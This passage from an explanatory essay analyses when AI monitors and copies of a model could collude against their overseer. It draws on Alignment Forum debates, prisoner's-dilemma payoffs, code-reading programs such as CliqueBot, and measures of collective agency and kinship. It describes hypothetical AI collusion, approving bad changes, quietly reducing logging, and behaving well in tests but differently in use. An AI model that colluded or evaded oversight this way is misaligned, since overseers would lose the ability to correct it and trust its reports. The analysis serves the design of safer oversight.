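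| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others can hardly observe | A fixed model without memory gives stable results |
| Systems know all this about each other | They know little of it | Each system learns only what its task requires |

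Whether adding systems makes collusion harder depends on how many defectors the collusion can survive. One reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter in a large circle finds enough allies more easily. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Both can be right. Suppose each monitor has a 10% chance of helping a bad change through, independently of the others. If the change needs help from every monitor, going from three monitors to ten lowers the risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10 billion. If help from any two is enough, the same increase raises the risk from 2.8% to 26%.

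### The argument that capable systems would cooperate

In a discussion on the Alignment Forum in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, and the researcher Adam Jermyn raised objections that add up to an opposing argument:

1. If all the systems do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, capable ones will look for a way to cooperate, and may find one that their designers missed (Yudkowsky).
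2. Copies of one model have no reason to betray each other (Jermyn).
3. Limits on communication will leak, because much of the economic value of models comes from using them over the internet (Jermyn).
4. Capable agents can model each other's reasoning, so each can cooperate on condition that the others probably will (Yudkowsky).
5. A group of capable systems is therefore likely to act together against its overseer.

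In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, the Alignment Forum's collection of his posts, Drexler answers that he only has to show that some arrangements avoid collusion, while his opponents have to show that it is unavoidable in every arrangement. An example of a similar arrangement that fails therefore doesn't refute him. He asked Yudkowsky for explicit assumptions and something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligent systems would include one that betrayed the rest, but questioned whether current training methods could produce such a set. He also accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate.

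Jermyn found Drexler's standard of proof unhelpful, because researchers have to decide which approaches are most likely to work. An overseer is in the same position. Knowing that some panel of models would not collude is little comfort without a reason to think the same of the overseer's own panel. But the critics have not shown that this panel would collude either, so the dispute depends on the individual premises.

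Yudkowsky's point about mutual benefit is strongest against the hope that different aims will stop systems from colluding. Suppose two models each want sole control of a company's servers, which is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If the overseer stays in charge, both get 0. If they push the overseer out and toss a coin for the servers, each has an expected value of 0.5, so they have a reason to cooperate even though they are rivals. A commenter called TekhneMakre made this argument about control of the universe, and Yudkowsky endorsed it. The reason to cooperate disappears only if each model dislikes the other's success as much as it values its own, which makes losing worth −1 and the coin toss worth 0. Yudkowsky thought that giving two models exactly opposite aims would take far more control over their goals than developers have.

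Drexler replied that Jermyn had shown only that some communication channels leak when security is flawed, which would remove one of six obstacles to collusion. The reasoning is fair, but leaks may become more common, since Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects more capable agents to increasingly create their own communication systems.

### Why a copy might not betray a copy

Whether copies betray each other depends on how they reason about each other. Suppose two monitors have both approved a bad change, and each can report the other or keep quiet. Let the payoffs be those that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*:

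| | Bob keeps quiet | Bob reports |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps quiet | 2 each | Alice −1, Bob 3 |
| Alice reports | Alice 3, Bob −1 | 0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if Alice takes Bob's choice as given, she does better by reporting. But if they are copies, Alice may reason that Bob will probably decide as she does. If q is the probability that he makes the same choice, she can expect 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 from keeping quiet and 3(1 − q) from reporting. Keeping quiet is better if q is above 2/3. At q = 0.9, keeping quiet is worth 1.7 and reporting is worth 0.3.

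Jermyn's premise therefore holds for copies that treat their choices as linked, a condition he stated. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody could build a model that reliably treats its copy as a stranger. Larger rewards for informers would raise the value of q at which staying silent is the better choice, but could not remove the problem for copies that always decide alike.

Drexler conceded that copies always give the same answer to the same question, and that they may also give answers to different questions that support each other's lies. For some purposes, he wrote, a designer must therefore count several copies as a single source of information. But he held that some limits still work on copies. They cannot coordinate on facts that only one of them has seen if they cannot exchange messages, and they cannot time their actions together without a common clock. An overseer can also rerun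 a copy from a saved state to see how it answers other questions, as in the protocols that rewind a single prover. However, none of this stops two copies from following a policy that both would have chosen from the start.

### Cooperation through readable code

Separate agents that care only about their own payoffs can also cooperate in a single round if they can read each other's code. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program to play the game above. Each program receives the other's code, then chooses whether to cooperate (keep quiet) or defect (report). In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program now known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

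1. If both submit CliqueBot, the programs match, both keep quiet and each player gets 2.
2. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program notices the difference and reports him.
3. Bob then gets 0 if his program reports and −1 if it keeps quiet.
4. Both are worse than 2, so Bob has no reason to switch, and neither does Alice.

The pair is an equilibrium even though the programs never exchange a message. The colluding debaters needed repeated rounds, and the two clouds needed a contract with deposits. These programs can collude without either, so Drexler's one-off decisions would not stop them. But two programs that always report are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes collusion possible but not certain.

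CliqueBot is brittle because it counts a single changed character as a difference. Two monitors that run on the same weights with different instructions would fail its test. A more flexible program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which states that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this, so it can also prove the statement itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that the argument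 works for searches of limited length if the limit is high enough.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must make opposite choices. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because it cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will too. In the monitors' game, this means that CupodBot keeps quiet and DupocBot reports it. Reading each other's code can therefore also help one system exploit another. A computer has checked this proof, as part of about 159,000 lines that set out the theory in the proof language Lean.

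### How much a system must know about its partner

A deployed model rarely has access to another model's full code. Its only information may be the other model's answers to questions, or the fact that both come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues therefore measure transparency on a scale from 0, where a program learns nothing about its partner, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. Each program also has a level of caution. A program with a level of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 80% to facing a program it would cooperate with.

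They tested eight programs in simulated populations where successful programs spread. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. With caution at 0.5, full cooperation appeared at a transparency of 0.14 if programs learned about each other's behaviour, and at 0.07 if they learned about each other's code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

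These figures do not transfer to language models because they describe eight short programs and one set of payoffs. Some of the outcomes also depend on an open question about proof length. If Duclaux and colleagues assumed the wrong answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

One of their theorems does not depend on the choice of programs. If both players can always change what they do without the other noticing, and neither chooses programs at random, the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players report. For example, if Bob can observe Alice's program only on a set of tests, she can submit one that keeps quiet in every test but reports him in the real case. Bob's program can't react to the difference because the tests don't reveal it.

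A model that behaves well in tests and differently in use is a danger to its overseer, but other models can't rely on it either. Yudkowsky's claim that capable agents could predict each other therefore needs the further premise that they have better access to each other than their overseer has to them. Copies may well have such access, because each can predict the others from what it would do itself. Publishing a model's weights may give everyone such access. An overseer who develops tools for reading a model's intentions also has a reason to keep those tools from the other models on the panel.

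### When a group counts as one agent

Copies may coordinate so well that it is misleading to count them separately. A comment in the thread *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* explains that stories about a single AI taking over always allowed for many copies, which coordinated so well that "one big agent" was the better description. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make this idea precise without asking what the members think or intend. By their definitions, a group is an agent in more than a trivial sense if three things are true:

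- A simpler model that treats the group as one decision-maker makes the same predictions as the detailed model, including after changes to the members or their surroundings.
- In the simpler model, this decision-maker always does what best serves some goal, whatever the rest of the system does.
- Its way of choosing changes in at least one case when the rest of the system changes.

In symbols, the first requirement is

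P(τ(V) after change y) = P*(V* after change ω(y)).

V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simpler one. The function τ summarises the details, and ω translates a change to the parts into a change to the whole. The last requirement is included because anything can be described as pursuing a goal under which every outcome is equally good.

At the payment company, the writer and the reviewer would count as one agent if treating them as a single system that wants less logging predicted what they do together. If the company blocked changes to the transfer log, the pair would have to try to reduce logging in some other record to meet this test, as a single system with that goal would.

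A group can have a goal that none of its members has. In a common design for learning systems, an actor chooses actions that a critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring. Neither tries to maximise the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that together they act as an agent that does. Something similar could happen with a writer trained to satisfy a reviewer, if the reviewer learned in training to predict the manager's ratings. Together they would pursue high ratings, whether or not the code was safe.

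The rule for combining members' choices also matters. In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues divided 1,000 citizens among five countries that voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Their error was 88.6% lower than if they had assumed no change when countries adopted the median vote, 95.0% lower under a more elaborate voting scheme, and 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. Collective agency can therefore be a matter of degree, and a panel's voting rule may affect how far its members act as one.

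Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be an agent in this sense under three conditions. Each member must follow a rule that stays the same however the rest of the system changes. The simpler model must not merge different inputs to the group's decision, and every change in it must correspond to a possible change in the detailed model. Rule engines that compare payments with accounting records could meet the first condition. AI models that their developers keep retraining on each other's output do not. An AI model with fixed weights applies the same rule to the same input, but its input may contain evidence that the system has changed. If the simpler model merges such inputs, the theorem no longer applies.

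Cryptographers cautiously assume that a single adversary controls all the corrupted parties. If several overseers form one agent with bad aims, this is literally true of them. Suppose five monitors decide by majority, so that the panel tolerates two corrupted members. If two of the five are one agent, the panel has four independent parties, one of which has two votes. Corrupting that party and any other yields three votes, enough to approve a bad change, so the panel is guaranteed to withstand only one corrupted party. If three of the five are one agent, corrupting that agent alone is enough.

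### Kinship

An overseer cannot easily test whether two monitors form one agent, but may know how their developers trained them. One proposed measure, kinship, is the fraction of training steps that two models share before their training diverges:

kinship = shared steps / total steps.

Suppose a developer trains a base model for 1,000,000 steps and then fine-tunes one copy as a writer and another as a reviewer, for 10,000 steps each. Their kinship is 1,000,000/1,010,000, or about 0.990. If they also shared the first half of the fine-tuning, it would be 1,005,000/1,010,000, or about 0.995. Kinship barely changes, even though the models share half of the training that shaped how they behave in use. If models acquire their aims mainly in fine-tuning, an overseer should count those steps separately, which would give a kinship of 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

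Kinship is also an imperfect guide to shared errors. Two models from different companies have a kinship of 0, but they can still make the same errors if they learned from much of the same text or read the same source.

There is even less evidence that kinship predicts shared aims. In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, different models colluded about as much as identical ones, which suggests that low kinship does not prevent collusion when the situation rewards it. The experiment does not show whether related models are more likely to share an aim that nobody gave them. Experimenters could test this by fine-tuning several critics from one base model, with some branching off early and others late, and having them score each other's failing work. If more closely related critics inflated each other's scores more, even after accounting for the mistakes they have in common,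 kinship would predict something besides shared error.

The cost of a diverse panel depends on when models acquire their aims. If they acquire them late in training, a developer can cheaply fine-tune many different monitors from one base model, though the monitors will still share its blind spots. If the aims come from the base model, each independent monitor needs its own base model.

Low kinship is not always safer, either. Suppose training produces a model with bad aims 10% of the time. If two models always share their aims, both are bad in 10% of cases. If their aims are unrelated, both are bad in 1% of cases, but at least one is bad in 19%. Two reviewers who must both approve a change should therefore be as unrelated as possible. But if either of two agents could leak the company's payment records alone, unrelated aims nearly double the risk.
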